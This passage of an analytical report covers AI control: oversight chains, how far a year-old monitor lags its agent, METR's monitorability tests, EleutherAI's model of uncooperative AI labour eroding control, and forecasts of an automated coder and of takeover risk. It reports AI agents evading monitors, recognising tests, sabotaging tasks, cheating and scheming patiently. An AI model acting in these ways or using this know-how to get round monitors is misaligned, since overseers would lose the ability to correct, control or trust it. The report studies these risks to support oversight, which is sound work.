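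### Chains of overseers

A series of overseers might handle a gap that is too large for one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step, and so on up to the strongest model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and the success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

A chain works only if every step does, so the overseer's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more places to fail. Whether adding them helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose the total gap is 800 points and each point of general ability adds a point of skill for both sides. In an even game, an overseer has a 50% chance against a model of equal general ability. In the last column, it has a 400-point advantage against such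 a model, so it would win 10 games in 11.

| Steps in the chain | Success in an even game | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

With four steps and the advantage, each overseer faces a model 200 points above it but still leads by 200 in the game. Each overseer wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). In the even game, each overseer is behind at every step, so adding steps lowers the chance of winning them all. Engels and colleagues find more generally that chains can help a lot when the game favours the overseer, and that a single step is best when it doesn't.

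Even in the good case, the chance of failure is two-thirds. The company would also have to succeed repeatedly as new models arrived. If each chain failed 10% of the time and any failure were permanent, the company's chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about six and a half rounds.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but models from the same company share training data and methods, so an overseer may share the blind spots of the one before it. If all four overseers in the example tended to fail on the same occasions, the chain would succeed more than 33% of the time, but at most 76%. Engels and colleagues accept that dependence between steps could make errors worse or milder.

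A more basic problem is that the chain needs each step to produce a model that people can trust, but the games measure only whether an overseer can catch an untrustworthy one. An overseer wins Backdoor Code by catching a model that has sabotaged a program, which is a success for control but no reason to make that model the next overseer.

### How far behind is a year-old monitor?

To work out how old its monitor can be, a company needs a measure that is easier to translate into time than Arena points. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, using at least four scores for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

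The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier analysis put the rise at about 15 points a year from April 2024. A trusted model that was at the frontier a year ago therefore trails today's best model by about 14 or 15 points. Among non-reasoning models, the trend was only 6 points a year, so a one-year delay used to produce a gap less than half as large.

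IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. That was almost exactly a year after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. On Epoch's trend, a new frontier model released in the week of Astra's launch would score about 168 points, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 174. The gap between such a model and its overseer depends on which earlier model a company is willing to trust.

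| Possible overseer | Release | ECI | Points behind the November 2026 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 7 |

The gap would stay near 15 points for as long as the trend held if companies could always trust last year's best model, but that model won't always be weak enough to trust. Suppose companies trusted Gemini 3 Pro because it scored low for stealth and situational awareness, but could trust no later model. The gap would then grow every year, from 15 points in November 2026 to about 29 a year later.

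Nobody seems to have tested whether a gap in ECI predicts success at oversight. But ten of the models in Engels and colleagues' games also have ECI scores, which allows a rough comparison. A straight-line fit to those ten gives about nine Arena points per ECI point. A year's delay would then correspond to roughly 130 Arena points, and in an even game, an overseer that far behind would win about 32% of the time. The 400-point gap would correspond to about three years, close to GPT-4's position in the table.

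This conversion is weak evidence, because all ten models predate GPT-5, most are small, and the two scales rank some of them differently. Qwen2-72B, for example, is about three ECI points above Gemma 2 27B but 33 Arena points below it. Arena scores also reflect which answers voters like, which may have little to do with spotting sabotage. Still, the conversion suggests that the headline figures at 400 points apply to a company with a very old monitor, and that a year-old monitor would do better but still fail far more than 5% of the time unless the game strongly favoured it.

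### Evidence since 2025

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is the closest thing to an independent check. METR gave AI agents an assigned task and a secret second task, and had other models monitor them by reading records of their work. It tuned each monitor to raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent runs. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more agents, and agents with longer time horizons evaded monitors more often. When the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons predicted fairly well how often an agent completed the secret task unnoticed.

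This is further evidence for a relative ceiling, from different models, different tasks and a different measure of ability. A ratio of time horizons is also easy to convert into a lag between the monitor and the agent. For example, if time horizons double every four months, a monitor a year older than the agent has an eighth of the agent's time horizon.

But METR used only six main tasks and nine extra ones, most of them short. It hadn't trained the agents to hide what they were doing, and they usually made little serious effort to hide it. The pattern was also less clear when monitors could read the agents' reasoning. METR's results are therefore evidence that the ratio matters, but they don't establish the ratio at which oversight becomes unsafe.

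Engels and colleagues' experiments have similar weaknesses. The researchers told the models to behave badly instead of training them to, because many of the models were proprietary and the researchers couldn't retrain them. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people. A model that can describe an escape in a role-play may not be able to carry one out. The games tested only single steps of oversight, so the results for chains of oversight come from theory. A model trained to defeat its overseer might do much better than these did, and so might an overseer trained for its job.

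No one appears to have repeated the four games with newer models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the work as a study of the capability gap and describes its own method as complementary. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that such measured relationships lack a theory of how to allocate oversight. The objection is fair, because a company has to decide which actions to assign to its best overseer, and an average success rate doesn't help it choose.

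### Narrowing the gap

A weak overseer can partly make up for its weakness with more computing power. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a reference point: using ten times as much computing power to make more independent attempts at a task adds exactly 400 Elo points. If one model makes 11 attempts, ten for one side and one for the other, the best attempt is ten times as likely to belong to the side with ten, and odds of ten to one are a 400-point lead.

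By this rule, an overseer 400 points behind in the game could catch up by using ten times as much computing power. To get its failure rate down to 5%, it would need about 190 times its original computing power. Older and smaller models are often cheap to run, so the tenfold increase might be affordable.

But the rule assumes that someone can pick out the best attempt. A monitor that reads the same record ten times and reaches ten different verdicts still needs a way to tell which one is right. If the monitor lacks the knowledge to understand an attack, it will probably miss the attack every time. In Backdoor Code, each reviewer already gave five verdicts and went with the majority. The overseen model may also have plenty of computing power, since companies run their best models at length on their most important work.

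Some of the gap is easier to close. In METR's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of the records because they were too long, which METR plans to fix by splitting them up. Developers can also train a weak model specifically for oversight, which should make it better at that task without making it much more dangerous in general.

Access to the overseen model's workings could help more, because it gives the overseer information about the model that the model can't get about the overseer. Reading a model's written reasoning is a limited form of this access. When METR let monitors see GPT-5's reasoning, their average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%, a gain of nearly 230 Elo points, according to figures it corrected in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors saw summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise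 found that monitors did better with a model's reasoning than with its actions alone.

This advantage shrinks if models' reasoning becomes less readable. Tools that examine the activity inside a model might make up some of the loss, since they don't depend on what the model writes. The overseer would still need to know which internal patterns indicate scheming, and developers have few confirmed real examples to learn from. Access to a model's reasoning or internal activity raises *a*G in the earlier formula, so the company can tolerate a wider gap in general ability.

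The most direct remedy is to trust stronger models. If a company had good evidence that a six-month-old model was safe to use as a monitor, it could cut the gap from about 14 ECI points to about seven without improving the monitor. The evidence would have to cover the model's motives as well as its abilities, since a model that recent may be capable of plotting.

That evidence seems to be getting harder to obtain. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning, though it scored about the same on most alignment tests. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. If he is right, companies will have to rely on older monitors, and the gap will widen even if the strongest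 models improve no faster than before.

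## What if control erodes gradually instead of failing at a threshold?

Control could also wear away without AI crossing any particular level, such as the skills, stages of automation and gaps between a model and its overseer considered so far. If AI does much of the work of building AI, a little bad work in one generation could lead to more in the next, and people might see only a slow decline.

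In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a mathematical model of this possibility, designed mainly by David Johnston. The model calculates whether the AI labour used to build each new generation of AI stays mostly cooperative. EleutherAI wants to find out which uncertainties decide the outcome, and eventually to build an early warning system for loss of control. It doesn't present the model as a forecast of one likely future.

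### Two pools of labour

The model divides AI labour into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind, partly because new training methods reuse much of the old ones.

EleutherAI measures uncooperative labour by task rather than by model, so a model that acts uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative total. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a mature audit would later flag it and if it tends to reproduce itself in successors. This definition is broader than scheming, since a habit of cheating on tests could qualify even in an AI with no long-term goal.

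Labour also moves between the pools. Cooperative AI and people sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, because they overlook something or don't understand their own systems well enough. EleutherAI calls this leakage. It goes only one way, because mistakes are unlikely to make an uncooperative system cooperative.

Two other quantities determine how much misbehaviour people can correct. Detect-and-fix coverage is the set of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that people have built up to deal with known kinds of misbehaviour. Failure surfaces are the ways of misbehaving that these don't cover. Uncooperative AI adds failure surfaces by finding ways around monitors, but they also grow when no AI is trying to hide anything, because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor.

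### The equations

The model's clock advances with AI labour rather than with calendar time, by one unit each time AI labour grows about 2.7-fold. A prime (′) marks a rate of change per unit of this clock.

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c the cooperative share (1 − u), and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The model keeps human labour fixed, so h shrinks as AI labour grows:

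h′ = −h

New uncooperative work comes from three sources:

G = k₁c + k₂h + pu

Here k₁ is the leakage rate for cooperative AI and k₂ is the rate for people. The third term represents uncooperative work reproducing itself, and p is how successfully it does so relative to cooperative work. If p is 1, the two reproduce equally well.

Correction then removes a fraction X of G, and the uncooperative share moves towards its share of all new work, F:

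u′ = γ[(1 − X)G/F − u]

F = c + h + pu − dXG

The turnover rate γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. The last term of F is the work that correction destroys, where d is the fraction wasted. A filter that blocks an answer wastes the work that produced it, whereas retraining a model mostly redirects its labour to the cooperative pool.

X depends on the contest between coverage and failure surfaces. Let b be the stock of problems that people have found but not fixed, s the stock they have fixed, and e the stock of failure surfaces, all relative to AI labour:

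b′ = m(c + h/a)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = n + vmu/F − e

X = s/(b + s + e)

Cooperative AI and people find problems at a rate set by m, where a is AI's skill at finding them compared with people's. Known problems are fixed at the rate ρ. Each unit of new AI labour adds n units of failure surface. Uncooperative AI adds more, and v is how much better it is at evasion than cooperative AI is at monitoring. The last term in each of the three growth equations accounts for dilution, meaning that old coverage and old failure surfaces matter less as AI labour grows.

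Monitors see a larger fraction than X, (b + s)/(b + s + e), because people can know about a problem before they fix it. The danger is a feedback loop in these equations, in which more uncooperative AI leads to more evasion, more evasion leads to less correction, and less correction leads to more uncooperative AI.

### One trajectory

EleutherAI starts from an estimate that AI speeds up developers by about 20%, which makes AI labour a fifth of human labour. At parity, AI contributes as much as people do, and removing it would halve the rate of progress.

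In the central case, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start. Monitors detect half of it, and people have fixed 28% of it. Leakage is 6.2% for both people and AI, and people still do most of the work, so about three-quarters of new uncooperative work comes from their mistakes. After correction, about 5.1% of all new work is uncooperative, so the share barely changes.

As people do less of the work, leakage from AI replaces leakage from people at the same rate, which changes little. But the self-reproducing part does change, because people's work no longer dilutes it. The observed shares and the last column below are calculated from the equations using the central settings.

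| Stage | AI labour relative to human labour | Uncooperative share | Share that monitors see | New uncooperative work that reproduces itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 5% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Parity | 1 | 6% | 3% | 33% |
| High-risk line | 10 | 10% | 5% | 62% |
| Plateau | Far above 1,000 | 25% | 8% | 84% |

If AI labour doubles every five months, it reaches parity after about a year and the level in the third row about 1.4 years after that. Nothing special happens at parity. The central path passes 20% only more than five years later, when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, and settles near 25%. EleutherAI calls any path that ends above 10% high-risk, but admits that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

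The plateau is not very secure. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language companion to the model, says small changes would tip this path into full takeover. In the model, if an accident pushed the uncooperative share to 50%, about 49% of new work would be uncooperative, so the share would fall back very slowly. With a slightly lower fix rate, it would not fall back at all. EleutherAI also trusts the model much less at such high shares, because the model leaves out what might happen in an open struggle between two large pools.

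### How fast the failures come

To see how much the outcome depends on the settings, EleutherAI ran the model hundreds of times, drawing seven of them at random from wide ranges. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. That figure depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it is not really an estimate of humanity's chances.

Most failing runs were faster than the central path. Among those that ended above 20%, the median run crossed 20% when AI labour was about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter crossed by the time AI labour was twice human labour, within about five months of parity, and the fastest tenth crossed at around parity. The slowest quarter took more than three years. So even if control erodes gradually, a company might have only months to respond.

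Current figures suggest that parity may be close. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. It warns that such counts can measure quantity over quality, whereas EleutherAI measures AI's contribution to progress. The paper also cites a November 2026 METR assessment that is better evidence of that contribution. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with help from its internal AI. If AI had caused the whole increase, Anthropic would already be near parity, well ahead of EleutherAI's central estimate, but extra computing power could also explain part of the increase.

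### Measured and guessed numbers

A few settings decide whether the central path ends above or below the 10% line.

| Setting | Central value | Basis | Change that keeps the share below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI | 6.2% | Inferred from today's estimated share | Half as much |
| Self-reproduction | Equal to cooperative work | Guess | About 30% weaker |
| Monitoring against evasion | Evasion has a 2-to-1 advantage | Guess | About three times as much monitoring |
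| Fix rate | Known problems halve in four months | Estimated from Anthropic's reports | About six times as fast |

The best-measured quantity is the rate of misbehaviour that monitors detect today, which EleutherAI puts at 2.5%. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 4.8% of production traffic for o3 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. In Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks, Gemini models committed sabotage in about 2–3% of runs, though the rate fell to fractions of a percent when the scenarios were more natural.

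A later experiment gives a similar number for AI doing safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. This setting is closer than ordinary chatbot traffic to the one EleutherAI wants to model, but the experiment covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of research.

The estimate of a true 5%, compared with the observed 2.5%, depends on how much the monitors miss, which nobody has measured directly. EleutherAI guesses that they miss half, based on tests in which monitors caught between 30% and 90% of agents with hidden tasks. With its widest ranges for the observed share and the fraction caught, the true share today could be from 1% to 67%. The leakage rate is calculated from the true share by assuming that share is roughly steady, so any error in it carries over.

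Long-run safety in the model depends on what cooperative AI does, because people's contribution shrinks towards nothing. Changing today's uncooperative share, people's leakage or people's skill at monitoring has little long-run effect and doesn't keep the central path below 10%.

Fixing known problems faster has a limit too. Even with an extremely high fix rate, the share settles at about 8%, because people can't fix problems they haven't found. This limit matters because known problems are the ones that automated researchers seem best placed to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, so an automated researcher could try hundreds of ideas. That might raise the fix rate a lot, but most of the remaining danger might still come from failures nobody has noticed.

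### The check against model cards

EleutherAI's model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an old AI model, because monitoring improves while the AI model stays the same. EleutherAI checked this against model cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. The cards report misaligned behaviour scores for several models, measured with successive versions of the auditing toolkit Petri. Scores for the same model tended to rise from one card to the next, as predicted.

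This is a weak test. The AI judges that assign the scores also changed with each card, so a stricter judge could have produced the same rise. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold would also expect better audits to find more. The test also doesn't cover self-reproduction, which the long-run result depends on most.

A more revealing prediction is that observed misbehaviour will start to curve upwards as AI takes over development, unless companies do more to suppress it. If the model is right about the cause, researchers should also find misbehaviour passing from one AI system to another. EleutherAI proposes keeping old systems and the settings in which people used them, so that auditors can re-test them with better tools. Once new tools stop finding more misbehaviour in an old system, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably not much higher than the measured rate.

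### What the model assumes

The model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing. EleutherAI accepts that this isn't true today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, uncooperative work would settle at about 1.5% of AI labour instead of 25%. The central result therefore depends on a change that hasn't happened yet and could stop well short of what the model assumes.

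The model holds leakage constant, although it could rise. Cooperation will more often get in the way of an AI that pursues broader goals. For example, a company might ask an AI to win more of the market for agents, which conflicts with honesty and caution more than a request to improve a benchmark score does. Leakage could also fall if developers learn to train more reliable AIs, but the model cannot represent a breakthrough in alignment.

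The constant settings also make failure look smooth, as EleutherAI points out. If leakage suddenly jumped, control would fail suddenly too. EleutherAI tested this with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which one generation of AI is far more hostile than the one before. When it raised leakage to 90%, uncooperative AI took over almost completely. Holding uncooperative AI's share to just over 10% at that leakage would take about 30 times as much success at both monitoring and fixing. The model shows what happens if the underlying rates change smoothly or not at all, so it isn't evidence that control will erode smoothly.

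EleutherAI leaves modelling the growth of AI labour to others, such as the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, and says its own results don't depend on takeoff speed because every rate is relative to that growth. This holds only if people find and fix problems faster as automation speeds up. The fix rate is based on a half-life of four months in calendar time. If AI labour doubled every three months and that half-life stayed the same, the fix rate would fall from 1.27 to 0.75. With the other settings unchanged, the central path would then end in takeover.

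People might not keep fixing problems at the present pace. Pistillo and colleagues note that human reviewers at Anthropic look at about 50 records of AI activity a week. At that rate, they would take nearly two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 warnings. They could work faster or hand the reviewing to AI, but a surge of problems could still overwhelm the people who fix them. EleutherAI's assumption of a constant fix rate leaves out that possibility.

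The model also assumes that cooperative AI produces effective monitoring. Like Wentworth, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI could produce misleading safety research even if it isn't scheming. Such research would count as new coverage in EleutherAI's equations even though it covered nothing, so a company could appear to triple its monitoring and get much less from it than the model predicts.

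Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. EleutherAI acknowledges that it can't represent AI control properly, because control measures can limit the harm from undetected misbehaviour. If the uncooperative share were 25%, many more of the actions a company relies on could do harm if they got past its safeguards, but the safeguards might stop them, so the chance of catastrophe wouldn't necessarily be 25%.

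### Slow change that ends in a jump

In another gradual model, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), alignment decays exponentially if people abandon oversight while AI's work exceeds what they can verify. But gradual pressures can also produce a sudden change. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents' objective includes both the firm's profits and their own test scores.

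Diversion partly limits itself. As useful AI work becomes scarcer, firms want to hire fewer people, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. But diversion also raises the risk of a shared disaster that would reduce profits without affecting test scores. If agents expect such a disaster, useful work is worth less to them, so they divert more, which makes the disaster more likely.

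Under some settings, the same economy can have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. It could then move from the first to the second because expectations changed, even if no AI became more capable. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible settings, and their central answers gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This evidence is thin, and Pinter treats it as exploratory.

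Pistillo and colleagues expect a jump for a different reason. They divide the handover of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and consider handing over decisions a "step change" in the risk of losing control. An agent that writes code can do limited damage before somebody notices, but one that can approve the release of its successor could undo every other safeguard. EleutherAI's model weights an hour of coding or decision-making by how much it contributes to progress. A company could therefore cross this threshold by changing who signs off on decisions, while its uncooperative share barely moved.

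### What would remain of the ceiling

If EleutherAI is right, developers could still define a ceiling by choosing a limit on the uncooperative share. The ceiling would be the amount of AI labour at which the share passes that limit. On the central path, a limit of 6% puts the ceiling at parity with human labour, 10% puts it at ten times human labour, and 20% puts it at thousands of times human labour. With a limit of 30%, there is no ceiling. Where risk climbs steeply, the exact limit matters much less, because a system that passes one limit will soon pass the others. Gradual erosion would help explain why experts haven't agreed on a capability level for loss of control.

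Such a ceiling applies to a company's whole research process, so replacing one dangerous model wouldn't necessarily restore control if its behavior had already spread to its successors. But if the company passed the ceiling, more monitoring could bring the share back down as long as cooperative AI still did most of the work.

The company would have to manage a trend, which gives some warning. In EleutherAI's runs, if observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than today, the chance of staying below the 10% line rose from 35% to 60%, and if it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. By the time AI labour was five times human labour, the corresponding figures were 79% and 22%. A rising rate is therefore a good reason to act. But a flat rate is only mildly reassuring, because every safe run had an unsafe counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe run's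 indefinitely.

### The case for a threshold

Someone who mainly fears a single catastrophe could accept all of this and still want a threshold, because the average rate of misbehaviour is a poor guide to the worst thing a system could do. Suppose a company's AI agents have 1,000 opportunities a year to cause a catastrophe and try to use 5% of them. If each of those 50 attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, the yearly risk is about 5%. At 1 in 100, it is about 39%. At 1 in 10, catastrophe is almost certain. The agents try equally often in all three cases, so the risk rises only because they are more capable.

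A patient schemer would be even harder to see in the trend. If it behaved well in a million tasks and betrayed its developers in the next, it would add almost nothing to the uncooperative share. EleutherAI expects sudden changes to leave a visible trace, because newly uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways around the monitors. But a model might already have learned during training how to evade them. In some pre-deployment tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors than its predecessor.

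Even temporary changes can matter if the harm is permanent, because a period of unusually good behaviour doesn't undo a loss of control during a bad one. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction vary over time, the fraction of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size of the swings.

The strongest opponents of relying on trends think the decisive failure will come without warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make the clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. Early disasters would come from much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from them. For example, after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, AI companies might argue for building defensive AI even faster. The incidents of 2026 give this argument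 mixed support. They came from AI well short of superintelligence, but Pistillo and colleagues note that company leaders have since called for slower progress at the frontier.

A companion page, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, notes that people usually learn to read warning signs through trial and error. EleutherAI's plan to re-test old models also depends on trial and error, since auditors learn what they missed only after the models have been at work for a while. That is a good way to learn about recoverable failures. To prevent an irreversible action, a company would need to decide in advance which capabilities make it possible and stop before its models have them, even if the measured rate of misbehaviour is still low.

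## When do forecasts imply the ceiling will be reached?

Nobody appears to have published a date for when AI models will reach the control ceiling, or even a probability that they will reach it in a particular year. Greenblatt said his group had not written down any probabilities because they depend so heavily on effort.

His reason is a good one, because the ceiling depends on the safeguards, the AI's access and the number of copies. Anyone who dated it would also have to predict how much companies will spend on control. Forecasters have mostly dated milestones in AI capability, so dating the ceiling requires picking a milestone and guessing how long after it control would fail.

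### The closest published figures

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, has come closest to giving odds. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He put the risk within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). In a public lecture that month, he spoke of a "high risk" within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

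A takeover would mean that the companies' control measures had failed, so his 10% is a minimum for the chance of such a failure within the year. The chance that some company passes its ceiling is probably higher, since a system too capable to control might not attack, either because it is aligned or because it is waiting.

Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the page for a podcast interview. That system would be above almost any plausible ceiling. In the same interview, which *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes at length, he called it "quite likely" that developers would become unable to control their systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. Although his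 estimate was about capability alone, one in three is therefore a fair reading of his odds that the frontier passes the ceiling within a year. The odds would be higher if the ceiling were well below superintelligence.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has said he is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. He was expressing a worry, not giving a median forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi records the argument that followed over what losing control means. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. Both meanings differ from the point at which a company's safeguards stop working.

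### Dating the automated coder

The most detailed forecasts are for the automated coder, an early milestone in research automation. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The method in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of time horizons on software tasks. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would need and extends the trend until it gets there. If today's best model has a time horizon of *h*, the automated coder needs *H*, and the time horizon doubles every *D* months, then

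months to wait = *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

Suppose the best model can do two-hour tasks with 80% success, and an automated coder needs to do tasks that would take a person three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That is a 3,000-fold increase, or about 11.5 doublings, which would take 64 months if the time horizon doubles every five and a half months, or 46 months if it doubles every four. If a time horizon of one working year is enough, it would take 40 months at the four-month rate.

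Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, made those changes in the spring of 2026, though the example's starting point of two hours is invented. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four because METR's revised measurements and the newest models showed faster growth. He also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the example, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about a year and a half, and the lower requirement by only six months. A threefold disagreement about the required time horizon changes the date relatively little because the trend covers a factor of three so quickly.

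The forecasters then make three adjustments to the straight line. First, they move the date later because investment, chip production and energy supply can't keep growing at their present rates. Second, they move it earlier because AI already speeds up some of the research that improves AI. The third adjustment is the most contentious: Kokotajlo and Lifland think each doubling of the time horizon should eventually take less time than the one before, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

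That last assumption can matter more than everything else. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that dropping it while keeping his other settings delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, the forecast moved up to 2030. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the setting for this effect could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

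The group runs the model many times with different settings, and each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. Lifland's adjustment in December 2025 added about a year and a half to his median, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. When a reader asked why they still differed by two years despite sharing a model, a reply on the project's blog, apparently from Lifland, gave a partly technical answer but attributed the biggest difference outside the model to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

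### Measuring the speed-up instead

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level that an automated coder might earn. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

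A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extend the speed-up minus one. If it is *u* today, an automated coder corresponds to *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then

months to wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028, almost exactly his April median.

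The forecast's weak point is its estimate of how much AI speeds up work at present. A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, raising the present speed-up from 1.2 to 4 moves the automated coder from spring 2029 to September 2027. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, but a company could measure the speed-up properly if it wanted to.

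All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking, but the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model too confident. He lowered his forecast for the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

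The group also said its dates assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. A pause or a new law would make the dates later.

### What the measurements show now

The time horizons behind the original method have grown too long for METR to measure well. The time horizon at 50% success rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even ignoring the difference between 50% and 80% success, 16 hours is seven doublings short of a working year. Kokotajlo had feared that METR would have basically given up on measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and METR has to pay skilled people to do them for comparison.

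A single time-horizon figure may also be becoming less informative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On the same tasks, the time horizon at 90% success would be more like hours or days. A forecaster could find that AI had already passed the requirement for an automated coder, or was still far from it, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

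AI companies have their own measures of how much research AI does. In September Anthropic said, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

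Neither company is measuring the automated coder. Their measures also can't be compared, because Anthropic counts the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports whether AI can do a certain kind of task at all. But even if the ratings are generous, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is hard to dismiss, because the same judge presumably produced both figures.

### The November revision

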